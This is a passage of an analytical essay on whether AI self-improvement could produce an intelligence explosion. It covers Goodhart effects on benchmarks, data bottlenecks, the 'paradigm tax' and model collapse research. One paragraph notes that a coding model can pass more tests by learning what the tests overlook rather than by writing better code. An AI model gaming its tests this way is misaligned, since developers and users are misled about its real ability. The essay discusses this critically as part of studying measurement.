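Many published claims of self-improvement lack the checks that would catch this problem. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60% tested the system on tasks not used to select changes, and only 22% checked the results of two or more complete reruns. Twenty-six of the studies claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, but only four of these compared the earlier and later improvers from the same starting point and with the same budget. The gains may still be real, but there is little evidence so far about whether systems can become better at making improvements, the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

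### Scores that stop tracking ability

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The lucky winner in the example above is a mild case, because a longer test would expose it. The problem is worse when a model can raise its score without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure. A coding model, for example, can pass more tests by writing better code or by learning what the tests overlook. Adding more tests of the same kind makes the score more precise but doesn't show which of these the model did, because the new tests overlook the same things.

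Reed expects unreliable information to stall an AI that improves itself in isolation, and calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity". In his example, Claude 8 uses a test to judge whether its new algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president, which only voters can settle. He sees an early sign of the problem in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

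That gap alone does not show that the score has stopped tracking ability. If maintainers accept half of the passing solutions from every model, a model that passes twice as many tests also does twice as much acceptable work. Reed's argument requires the gap to widen as developers push the score up. He says they can raise scores without getting more work accepted, but he doesn't show how often this happens. His argument is strongest for skills like winning elections, where the laboratory has no access to the real outcome. In AI research, the laboratory can at least train the new model and see what it does.

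Even so, seeing what a model does doesn't show whether it is better. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, makes this point about AI research in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He grants that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text it hasn't seen. But a model that scores better on such a measure is not always more useful to people. The best researchers balance many measures at once and get many ideas to work together. Lambert says that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the challenge is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other skills.

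Lambert thinks an explosion requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself and keeps running without losing efficiency, and he expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He argues that agents can optimise only a narrow range of things and that adding more of them leads to repetition. He also cites, as a minor friction, the people who decide which projects get computing power. He predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

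Lambert's claim is milder than Reed's. He expects rapid progress in 2026 and large social changes soon after, and denies only that AI will take off by itself. His reasons are plausible, but they come from experience building models rather than from measurements of how much each round loses. Better models might also get better at balancing many measures, which would reduce the friction. He also doesn't say what scale the straight line is on, which matters because a straight line on one benchmark can be a steep curve on another.

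The dispute also affects how people interpret the latest evidence. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio objects that benchmarks cover only problems that fit on a test, usually ones whose answers a computer can check. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. His objection casts less doubt on progress in coding than on what the estimate can show about other abilities.

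### Zenil's theorem about closed loops

Hector Zenil of King's College London has tried to prove that closed loops fail. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, represents real data by a probability distribution P and the output of the model in generation t by a distribution Qₜ. The next model learns from a mixture of the two:

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

Here αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. If it is zero, each model learns only from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. A phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing will probably be missing from a sample of 100,000 phrases, so the next model isn't trained to produce it. Variety shrinks from one generation to the next, which is one form of model collapse.

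The model also drifts. If μₜ is some average property of its output and μ_P is the true value, then

μₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)μₜ + αₜμ_P + random error

The middle term pulls the model back towards the truth. Without it, errors accumulate in a random walk, and their variance grows in proportion to the number of generations. Zenil argues that the same thing happens if αₜ starts high but falls to zero. If αₜ stays above a fixed minimum, an ideal learner converges on P. For example, with a steady 5% outside signal, about 8% of the learner's original error would remain after 50 generations.

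Zenil then argues that accounts of the singularity require αₜ to fall to zero, because they describe systems that need less and less outside help. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he counts feedback from an environment, results from a simulator and checks by an external verifier as outside signal, and a system could get plenty of all three without people. Good's argument requires a machine that can design better machines, and such a machine can keep running experiments.

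The share of outside data can also shrink while the amount grows. If a laboratory doubles its outside data in each generation but quadruples its model-written data, αₜ tends to zero while the amount of outside information grows without limit. Zenil's random walk also depends on the random error staying the same size. Larger training samples would reduce that error, and if its variance halved in each generation, the total drift would remain bounded even with no outside signal.

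Using P as the standard of success has another problem. When P is the distribution of human writing, as in Zenil's main example, a model that matched it perfectly would write just as people do, mistakes included. The theorem is therefore about how well a model imitates its data, while an intelligence explosion would require a model to surpass the people who produced that data. Zenil is right that a closed loop can't gain information about P, but, as with Benthall's predictor, a system can prove new theorems without new information about the world.

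Zenil says his results don't apply to systems with fixed rules and an external evaluator, such as programs that learn board games by playing themselves. He adds that these programs depend on a perfect verifier, which open-ended fields lack. A verifier that is itself a trained model could degrade along with the system it judges, and a fixed proxy would become less reliable as the system optimized for it, as Goodhart's law predicts. But a verifier doesn't have to be perfect, since Angluin and Laird's result implies that one that errs at random 10% of the time raises the data requirement by only about 60%. Blind spots are the real danger, and the theorem doesn't address how common or how harmful they are. As a remedy, Zenil proposes combining neural networks with a search for short programs that could have generated the data, so that a system learns causes as well as correlations.

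### Buying reliability

The main reply to this argument is that developers can pay for better information. The error in an average score falls with the square root of the number of questions, so cutting the noise from 1 point to 0.1 takes 100 times as many questions. In the worked example, that raises the true gain about sevenfold. Developers can reduce the cost by screening candidates on a short test and giving the long one only to those that pass, though this works badly if the short test is almost pure noise. The cost rises as improvements get smaller, because detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many questions. AI may make questions cheaper to write and run, so the cost of progress could rise or fall.

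Replication often takes comparatively few resources. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) introduces a stricter procedure called REUSE, in which the system learns whether it may keep a change but doesn't see the scores, so it is harder to tailor later changes to the test. If the developer sets the acceptable risk at 5%, for example, there is at least a 95% chance that every change accepted during the whole process is a real improvement. Chen and colleagues report that existing evaluation methods let through up to 20.7% false improvements in live experiments, while REUSE let through none.

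A strict test rejects small real improvements along with false ones, so it doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Several other cautious rules that Hu and Tang tried did no better over whole runs than keeping the top scorer. REUSE's guarantee also covers only tasks like those in the benchmark. If the benchmark measures the wrong thing, every accepted change can make the system better at those tasks without improving the ability that matters.

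Proof is the most reliable check. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Zhang and colleagues show that no procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. That doesn't rule out proofs about particular changes, just as programmers can prove that individual programs will eventually stop even though no procedure can decide this for every program. The larger difficulty is that a proof needs an exact statement of the goal. An AI can prove that a faster routine gives the same outputs as a slower one, but nobody knows how to write "better at research" as a formula. Zhang and colleagues observe that working systems use statistical tests instead of proof.

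To reduce systematic error, developers need graders that make independent errors. If two graders each independently miss 10% of faults, both will miss only 1%. If they are copies of the same model, they may both miss the same 10%, and adding a third copy won't help. Chen and colleagues therefore want final checks to use new tasks and a grader that doesn't share the errors of the one that guided development. In software, an independent check might be a different set of tests or bug reports from users. For a new drug it is a clinical trial, and for Reed's presidential candidate it is an election, neither of which an AI sealed inside a data centre can carry out.

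## The view that shortages of data slow the loop but do not stop it

The third group accepts that good data are scarce and take time to collect. They expect self-improving AI to ease the shortage, because finding better data and faster ways to run experiments is research, and such an AI would do a great deal of it.

### Scarce scientists and slow experiments

Loosemore and Goertzel made an early version of this argument in their reply to Sandberg's list of possible limits. They assume that an AI already exists that can compete with the best human researchers, and ask whether slow experiments would stop it from becoming 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. They accept that some experiments may be impossible to speed up by running many shorter ones in parallel. But they argue that companies complain that research staff are expensive and hard to find, not that physical processes are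 too slow. It would be a coincidence if experiments had reached the fastest speed physics allows at the same time as laboratories ran short of scientists.

Loosemore and Goertzel find it implausible that a shortage of scientists and the physical limits on the speed of experiments would both hold research back at once, because the two limits are connected. Scientists invent experimental methods, so if the world had twice as many scientists, some of them would find ways to run experiments faster. A world that is short of scientists therefore can't have found all the fastest methods yet. Loosemore and Goertzel infer that the physical limits lie further off, but they admit that nobody has a solid basis for saying where.

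Top AI scientists are still scarce. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that the people behind the field's biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". Meta has reportedly offered $100 million signing bonuses to lure key researchers from its rivals.

Still, a shortage of scientists doesn't show that experiments are fast enough. A sensible company hires scientists until the money for another would do as much good spent on equipment or data, so it usually wants more of all three. AI companies compete for researchers while spending tens of billions of dollars on computing, and Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen sharply to billions a year. The coincidence argument is much more effective against the claim that experiments have reached an absolute physical limit than against the claim that slow experiments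 hold research back.

The argument also shows only that a speed-up is possible, not how large it would be. Suppose a research project spends 80% of its time on thinking and 20% on waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast would finish in 0.8/1,000 + 0.2 of the original time, or about five times as fast. If it also made the experiments ten times as fast, the project would go about 48 times as fast. For the whole project to go 1,000 times as fast, the experiments would have to go 1,000 times as fast too.

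Loosemore and Goertzel suggest that an AI with 1,000 times human intelligence might fit the next thousand years of science into one year. They add in parentheses that this assumes the speed of physical experiments doesn't become a significant factor, but whether it does is the point in dispute. Elsewhere they are more cautious and warn that even the least expected factor could determine the speed of progress.

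AI seems to have sped up work at Anthropic far more than it sped up progress. Staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR estimates that benchmark scores rose only about twice as fast as before. The figure of 12 comes from informal polls and interviews and may be far too high, but one would expect some gap. *My picture of the present in AI* explains an earlier, smaller gap, in which AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the relevant labour, better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, and AI progress depends on more than better algorithms.

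### Three phases of progress

Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks makes the case in more detail and divides the coming years into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up models until AI matches humans at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion inside a data centre, during which AI gets better at AI research very quickly but may improve much more slowly at unrelated work. In the third, broad deployment, AI learns thousands of particular jobs from data about each one. The phases would overlap, but the division is useful because a shortage that matters in one may be harmless in another.

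The second phase begins roughly at "AI-human parity", the point at which a company's AIs alone could make a year's worth of progress, at the 2020–25 rate, as quickly as its human researchers could without any AI developed after 2020. People and AIs have different strengths, so Forethought guesses that together they might supply ten times as much research labour as the people alone. It attributes about half of research progress to labour and the rest to computing power. On that assumption, the extra labour speeds up software progress by about the square root of ten, or roughly threefold, and overall AI progress by about twofold.

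Forethought concedes most about the first phase, which it has studied least. It accepts that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce what developers gain from larger pretraining runs, and gaps in what the data covers may be a bigger problem. Models have plenty of code to learn from but few examples of research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly between tasks, developers may have to construct data for most parts of an AI researcher's work.

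Reed told Transformer that the need for data will slow an intelligence explosion because a system can't master AI research without it. That research includes designing experiments, coordinating dozens of lines of research and running computing clusters the size of small cities. Much of the knowledge it requires is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has run. If Reed is right about the period before AI reaches parity, the explosion would start later, but Forethought could still be right about what happens afterward.

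Recent evidence on the first phase is mixed. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts, and the organisers concluded that the agents lacked the judgement for such work. METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a significant bottleneck, in data or anything else, that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR is not confident about this. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

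Patel seems to have become much more optimistic about this phase. In November 2026 he said that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, according to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

Forethought expects data problems to be easier once the second phase begins, because an AI company can watch its own research. If a model does badly at a research task, the company can study the failures, write better tests and have other AIs think for a long time to produce good demonstrations. Human experts can also contribute until fairly deep into the explosion.

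Forethought doesn't expect a lack of data to matter much in this phase. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate gains in efficiency, which means reaching the same capability with less computing and less data. With a roughly fixed stock of chips, developers couldn't keep multiplying their training data anyway. In RL today, a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a single reward, so developers could get much more feedback from each task by scoring the steps along the way. Forethought expects this to be a large, one-time gain. The two slowdowns it takes seriously concern the quality and coverage of the data.

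### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things that people have built. A demonstration by a skilled undergraduate falls below this ceiling, and one by a superintelligence would be above it. Forethought admits that the concept is vague, because developers can put more or less work into improving what an expert gives them.

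Until recently, improving data mostly meant getting closer to this ceiling, because developers were paying to copy skills that already existed. Developers filtered out bad web pages, and data companies replaced casual workers with credentialed experts. More than 100 former investment bankers reportedly earned around $150 an hour building financial models for OpenAI. Mechanize turns existing software into exercises in which a model has to rebuild it.

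Above the ceiling there is nobody to copy, so an AI has to construct data better than any it has seen. One way is to let a model think about a problem for much longer than usual, then train its successor to produce an equally good answer quickly. The successor can then think for a long time and do better still. This method, called iterated distillation and amplification, uses a lot of computing power. Another is to set problems that people cannot yet solve but whose answers they can check. Human experts already build some RL environments like this, and a model that succeeds in them produces demonstrations that no human could. Forethought therefore expects data to keep improving above the ceiling, but with more effort.

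Forecasts could be too optimistic if they overlook that effort. They extrapolate past gains in efficiency, and some unknown share of those gains came from better data. Call that share *d*, and suppose that improving the data becomes *k* times as slow above the ceiling while everything else improves at its old rate. Each step of progress then takes

1 / (1 − d + d/k)

times as long as before.

| Share of progress due to better data | Data improve half as fast | Data improve a fifth as fast | Data stop improving |
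|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14 times as long | 1.25 times | 1.33 times |
| 50% | 1.33 times | 1.67 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |

If better data account for half of progress or less, the ceiling can at most double the length of each step, even if data stop improving. If they account for three quarters, the delay could be much longer. Forethought and Reed are on opposite sides, but both find it quite plausible that better data explain a large fraction of the measured gains, which is the premise that makes the ceiling matter. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes trials to isolate the role of data, which would help more than further argument.

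Forethought offers one reason to think the effect is small. In many fields, training data have been approaching the human ceiling for some time, and software progress may not have slowed there. Forethought calls this plausible but doesn't demonstrate it. The acceleration at Anthropic fits the idea, but growing help from AI or extra computing power could have hidden a slowdown. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

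Even reaching the ceiling of human expertise can be slow. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds RL environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that a lack of human expertise severely limits this work. To train models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, his company needs experts at attacking AI systems, and the supply of them is limited. He said that going too fast produces "slop", though he thinks this could eventually change. His experience counts against the assumption that extracting human expertise is the easy part.

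Above the ceiling, it is hard to know whether the new data are better. Forethought replies that checking an answer is easier than finding it, which is true of many problems in mathematics and programming. This is less clear for research plans. A model that thinks for longer might produce a better plan or just a more elaborate one, and it could take months to get results that show which.

### The paradigm tax

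The second slowdown comes from the way AI would reach parity. Early in the explosion, AIs would outnumber human researchers, work faster and know more, but Forethought expects them to need far more examples to learn something new. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much text as a person ever takes in. They understand the transformer, the architecture behind most of them, only because people followed the original paper with millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers to questions and programs that use it.

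If an AI invents something to replace the transformer, there will be no existing literature about it. The AI can write a paper on its invention and add it to the next model's training data, but a few papers can't replace a large and varied body of examples. The AI also might not understand its own invention well. Forethought points out that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. An AI might therefore fall behind people at the techniques it created, even if it matches them at the ones it inherited. New programming languages and new ways of organising research would cause the same problem, because RL environments built around the old ones would become less useful.

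Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". A company can address it by generating millions of worked examples of the new technique, or by developing models that learn from fewer examples. It can also avoid the tax by sticking to familiar techniques, but giving up some promising new ones also slows progress.

A shortage of data about a new invention would probably slow AI down only a little in some cases and a lot in others. A new programming language needs a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, so a model can write thousands of practice programs and find out immediately which ones run. A new theory of how networks learn has no such automatic check, and a model that misunderstands the theory will write examples that spread the misunderstanding. People are slowed down too, since nobody has ten years' experience with a technique invented last month. Forethought expects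 AI to eventually become much better than people at adapting, because thousands of copies can practise a new technique at once.

Reed questions whether there would be many new paradigms. He told Transformer that inventing them is probably what an automated researcher would be worst at. If so, the tax would rarely apply, but only because the breakthroughs that a fast explosion requires would be rare. He says little about why this skill would lag so far behind the rest.

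A reader's comment on Forethought's essay raises a more serious problem. As a field advances, researchers have to keep developing a sense of which ideas are promising, and there are never many examples of the newest ones. Acceleration might be very hard or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. In that case, weak sample efficiency would prevent the explosion from starting, whereas Forethought treats it as a drawback that arises once the explosion is under way.

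Forethought anticipates this in a footnote. It argues that at parity, people would in practice still do the parts of research for which there is little data, and that AIs working without people would manage by checking constantly and thinking an enormous amount, making up the lost time elsewhere. This is reasonable at the beginning, when people still know the methods. It is less convincing later, because people would have less time to learn each new method before another replaced it. The AIs would have to be efficient learners by then, and Forethought is betting that they would be.

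### How much longer it might take

Forethought considers both slowdowns fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made the software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. In its example, without a data bottleneck, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the bottleneck, the two stages might take six months and a month and a half, raising the total from five months to seven and a half. Progress still accelerates in this example because both stages are assumed to slow by the same proportion.

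The estimate is a judgement, since Forethought doesn't calculate the size of either slowdown. Even two modest slowdowns could together exceed the limit. If each made every step take one and a half times as long, and their effects multiplied, the explosion would take 2.25 times as long. The estimate may still be about right, but nobody has the data to narrow it much.

This view assumes that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself, which is also disputed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. He acknowledges that he may be wrong, but if he is right, there would be no explosion with or without a shortage of data.

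Forethought identifies a separate threat that its estimate omits. Some improved algorithms work better when developers train larger models on more data, so progress might be half as fast if computing power for training stayed fixed. Forethought says this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion, but classes it as a shortage of computing power. Someone could therefore accept all of Forethought's claims about data and still doubt that the explosion will happen.

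Reed expects a much longer delay than Forethought does. He told Transformer that collecting a new kind of data, finding that the first attempt fails and learning how to use the data properly would lengthen the takeoff by several years, which is also a judgement. The estimates differ partly because Reed includes learning to make chips, which a software intelligence explosion doesn't require. The rest of the difference comes from disagreement about how quickly an AI company can produce data on research skills that nobody has recorded.

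In the third phase, AI would have to learn the jobs it had skipped while concentrating on AI research. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries it would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. That depends on whether learning algorithms developed on digital tasks transfer to other work, and whether large numbers of people record themselves at work. Patel is much less hopeful about this phase. Transformer reports that he suspects models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert demonstrations in every field.

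Companies would also have to share data that they now guard from competitors. Forethought expects AI companies either to pay very high prices for this data or to train a private model for each customer that no competitor could use. Companies would accept private models more easily, but Forethought concedes that AI would learn more slowly from them than from data pooled across many firms. Reed thinks that the holders of guarded data have far more power than they realise and should use that power.

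## What happens when models train on data made by models

Forethought expects AI systems to write much of their own training data once they surpass the best data people can easily supply. The obvious danger is model collapse. Zenil's theorem describes one version of it, but the mechanism is easier to see in a system much simpler than a language model.

### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose people's heights follow a bell curve, which is completely described by its mean and its variance, a measure of how widely the heights are spread. A very simple model of the heights consists of the mean and variance of a sample of *n* people. It generates synthetic data by drawing *n* new heights from the bell curve with that mean and variance. The next model is fitted only to these new heights and generates *n* more, and so on.

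Each fit loses a little of the spread. A sample's average lies in the middle of that sample, so the points are slightly closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. If each model estimates variance in the obvious way, by averaging the squared distances from the sample's mean, then after *t* rounds

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With *n* = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. Most runs end with less, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull up the average. In the median run, about 13% remains.

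Statisticians can correct the estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance constant. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the variance still shrinks to zero even with this correction. This happens because gains and losses multiply, so a curve that loses 10% of its variance and then gains 10% ends up with 99% of what it had. They also find that the collapse takes roughly *n* rounds, so with a million points per round it would take about a million rounds.

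Text loses rare words in the way Zenil describes. Even if the next model learns every word's frequency perfectly, a synthetic corpus the same size as the original has about a 37% chance of omitting a word that appeared once in the original. According to Suresh and colleagues, a word that appears *c* times in the original survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−c/k). Over 100 rounds, a word that appears 1,000 times is almost certain to survive, while one that appears ten times has a chance of roughly 10% to 26%.

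### The experiment that made the worry famous

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia text. They then split that text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which gave them a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation on this synthetic data and used it to generate another dataset. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

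The researchers measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text cut it from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

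A laboratory that keeps its data is much closer to the second version. The first version was also unusually harsh because the models generated text using beam search, which searches for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unlikely text even before any is lost by chance.

Shumailov and colleagues attribute model collapse to three kinds of error. The first comes from training on a finite sample, and it is the only one that shrinks as the sample grows. The other two arise because a network may not be flexible enough to represent the real data and because the training procedure may favour some patterns over others.

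Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of "collapse". Under some of them, any rise in error counts as collapse. Others require the error to grow without limit, rare data to vanish, or the model to start producing things that the real data never contained. The *Nature* paper includes a proof that the expected error of a repeatedly fitted bell curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the error grows because the mean wanders, as in Zenil's random walk, and not because the spread shrinks.

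### Keeping the old data

The original data still exists after a model is trained on it, so later models can train on both that data and synthetic data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. In some sequences, each new synthetic dataset replaced the last, while in others the synthetic data accumulated alongside the original. The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when the data was replaced, but stayed level or fell when it accumulated.

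Accumulating also gives later models more data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a third version with purely synthetic datasets that grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly. In the replacement runs, sampling less randomly sped up the decline, which suggests that beam search did make the *Nature* result look worse than ordinary sampling would have.

They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let E be the error of the first model, which trains on real data only. With replacement, each round adds fresh noise of the same size, so after *n* rounds the error is n × E. With accumulation, the data from round *i* make up only 1/i of the pile. Their noise moves the fit by 1/i as much, and therefore adds 1/i² as much squared error:

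error after n rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64), however many terms it has. If the data are purely synthetic but the dataset grows, the terms are 1/i instead, and their sum grows without limit, though very slowly.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
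| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

(Errors are multiples of E.)

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) examines the same limit for statistical models more generally. Fast-growing datasets can also limit the error without the old data, as in Zenil's model. In the regression example, the error would stay within the same limit as with accumulation if the dataset in round *i* were i² times as large as the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) studies how quickly datasets have to grow, and finds that they must grow even faster when each model's estimates are biased.

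By round 100 of the accumulation example, real data make up only 1% of the accumulated data, but the error is still bounded. Zenil's argument that a vanishing share of outside data leads to collapse doesn't apply to this case, because his model doesn't include the older synthetic data that help stabilize each generation.

Accumulation didn't always work perfectly. In a sequence of models that generated pictures of faces, the error kept rising slowly, and the later models no longer seemed to draw details such as glasses. Under the bound, the error ends up 64% higher than the first model's and never falls below it, so a thousand rounds of synthetic data leave the model slightly worse. Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but any improvement has to come from something else.

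### When a little synthetic data is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much gloomier conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data are synthetic, larger datasets can stop helping. They also study linear regression, but their dataset contains a fixed share *p* of synthetic examples, and the rule behind those examples differs from the true one by a fixed amount, the mismatch. As the dataset grows, ordinary errors shrink towards zero, but an extra error remains:

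extra error ≈ p² × mismatch

This error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so a small share adds little. If the mismatch is 1, 1% synthetic data adds an error of 0.0001, 10% adds 0.01, and 50% adds 0.25. The error from 1% is negligible for a model whose other errors total 0.1. But once those other errors fall to 0.0001, half of the remaining error comes from the synthetic data, and collecting more of the same mixture will never remove that half. Giving synthetic examples less weight won't remove it either, unless their weight falls towards zero.

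The two results mostly answer different questions, though they seem to contradict each other. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without bound, and find that it doesn't. Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a growing dataset keeps improving the model, as the same amount of real data would. It doesn't, even when data accumulate, because the error levels off at 1.64 times E however large the dataset becomes.

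The more pessimistic result depends on the mismatch staying fixed, which is reasonable if one flawed model writes all the synthetic data. If the generator improves as real data come in, the mismatch shrinks and the floor drops. Dohmatob and colleagues find that poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, although this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

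*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data? (2024)* uses a simple statistical model of language. In this setting, training on synthetic data alone always ends in collapse, but training on a mix of real and synthetic data can keep the result close to the original if the developer carefully limits the synthetic part.

### What a verifier adds

All of these results concern unchecked synthetic data. In practice, developers usually discard bad examples before training. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds this step to the regression problem. The verifier uses an estimate of the true relationship, which may be somewhat wrong. It accepts synthetic examples that are close enough to that estimate and gives no other feedback. The next model trains only on the accepted examples.

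Filtering removes examples that are far off, which reduces random error, but it also shifts the remaining examples towards the verifier's estimate, which adds bias. At first the reduction in random error can easily outweigh the added bias, especially if the original model was trained on little real data, so verified synthetic data can make a model better than the real data alone did.

Yi and colleagues prove, though, that over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's biased estimate if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Suppose the right answer is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier. A model that starts at 5 moves to 3, then 2, then 1.5, and eventually settles at 1, which cuts its error by four fifths. But a model that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.6, then 0.8, and also settles at 1, which makes its error five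 times as large. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the final value.

This is the same blind spot described in the discussion of systematic error. It also explains where the improvement comes from. Each yes or no carries at most one bit of information, but millions of them can transfer a good deal of the verifier's information.

Yi and colleagues' experiments show information passing from a verifier to the model whose output it filters. They trained a small image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the best 10% of its own output, as judged by a verifier that had trained on 60,000 real digits. The generator reached 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, image quality levelled off early or declined. In a second experiment,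 a language model with 135 million parameters learned to summarise news from its own best summaries. It improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while the same model without filtering made no real progress. This verifier effectively had the answers, because it scored each summary by its overlap with one a person had written.

Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, consider an unbiased verifier that accepts answers within a set tolerance of the right one. Repeated training with this verifier can shrink the original model's error by a constant factor each round, so there is no ceiling of the kind Yi and colleagues found.

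Even then, stricter checking isn't always better. When the checker's tolerance is small compared with the randomness in the model's answers, halving it cuts the error inherited from the original model by a factor of about 16, but also halves the number of accepted answers. If training updates only some of the model's parameters, as some methods do to save computation, tightening the tolerance first lowers the overall error and then raises it. Some randomness in the answers also helps. If a model always gives its most likely answer, the accepted answers are mainly to questions it could already answer, and it learns little from them.

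### Synthetic text in large training runs

Much of this theory is about linear models. The closest thing to a test at realistic scale is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), in which Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text. They compared ordinary web pages with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages that a model had rewritten in clearer prose or as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters that a model had written from keywords.

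Rewritten pages alone were no better than the originals. But at the larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same accuracy five to ten times as fast. Textbooks alone did noticeably worse than web pages. A mixture containing one third textbooks overtook web pages after about 20 billion tokens, but one containing two thirds textbooks did worse than web pages.

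This pattern fits the theory fairly well. A rewritten page keeps most of what its human author knew, so the mismatch with real text is small. A textbook chapter written from keywords contains only what the generator has learned, and the generator in these experiments was a fairly weak model with 7 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues also found that text from larger generators was not necessarily better to train on than text from one with about 8 billion parameters, which weakens the hope that each generation of models will write much better training text for the next.

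The speed-up is probably smaller for a leading laboratory. The ordinary pages in these experiments came from an unfiltered crawl, and part of the benefit of rewriting a messy page comes from cleaning it up. Kang and colleagues also trained only one generation on synthetic text, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen after ten. Still, the K2 Team used trillions of synthetic tokens, which suggests that developers find the benefits real.

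Models can also improve training data by filtering it. Yang and colleagues describe a project called DataComp for Language Models, which found that having a model choose which web pages to keep was the most important step in building a good training set. A model trained on the result matched the previous best performance for its class with 40% less computing. The filter doesn't change the text it keeps, so the sampling errors behind the shrinking bell curve don't arise, but it can discard rare material that is valuable.

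### Machine-made text on the web

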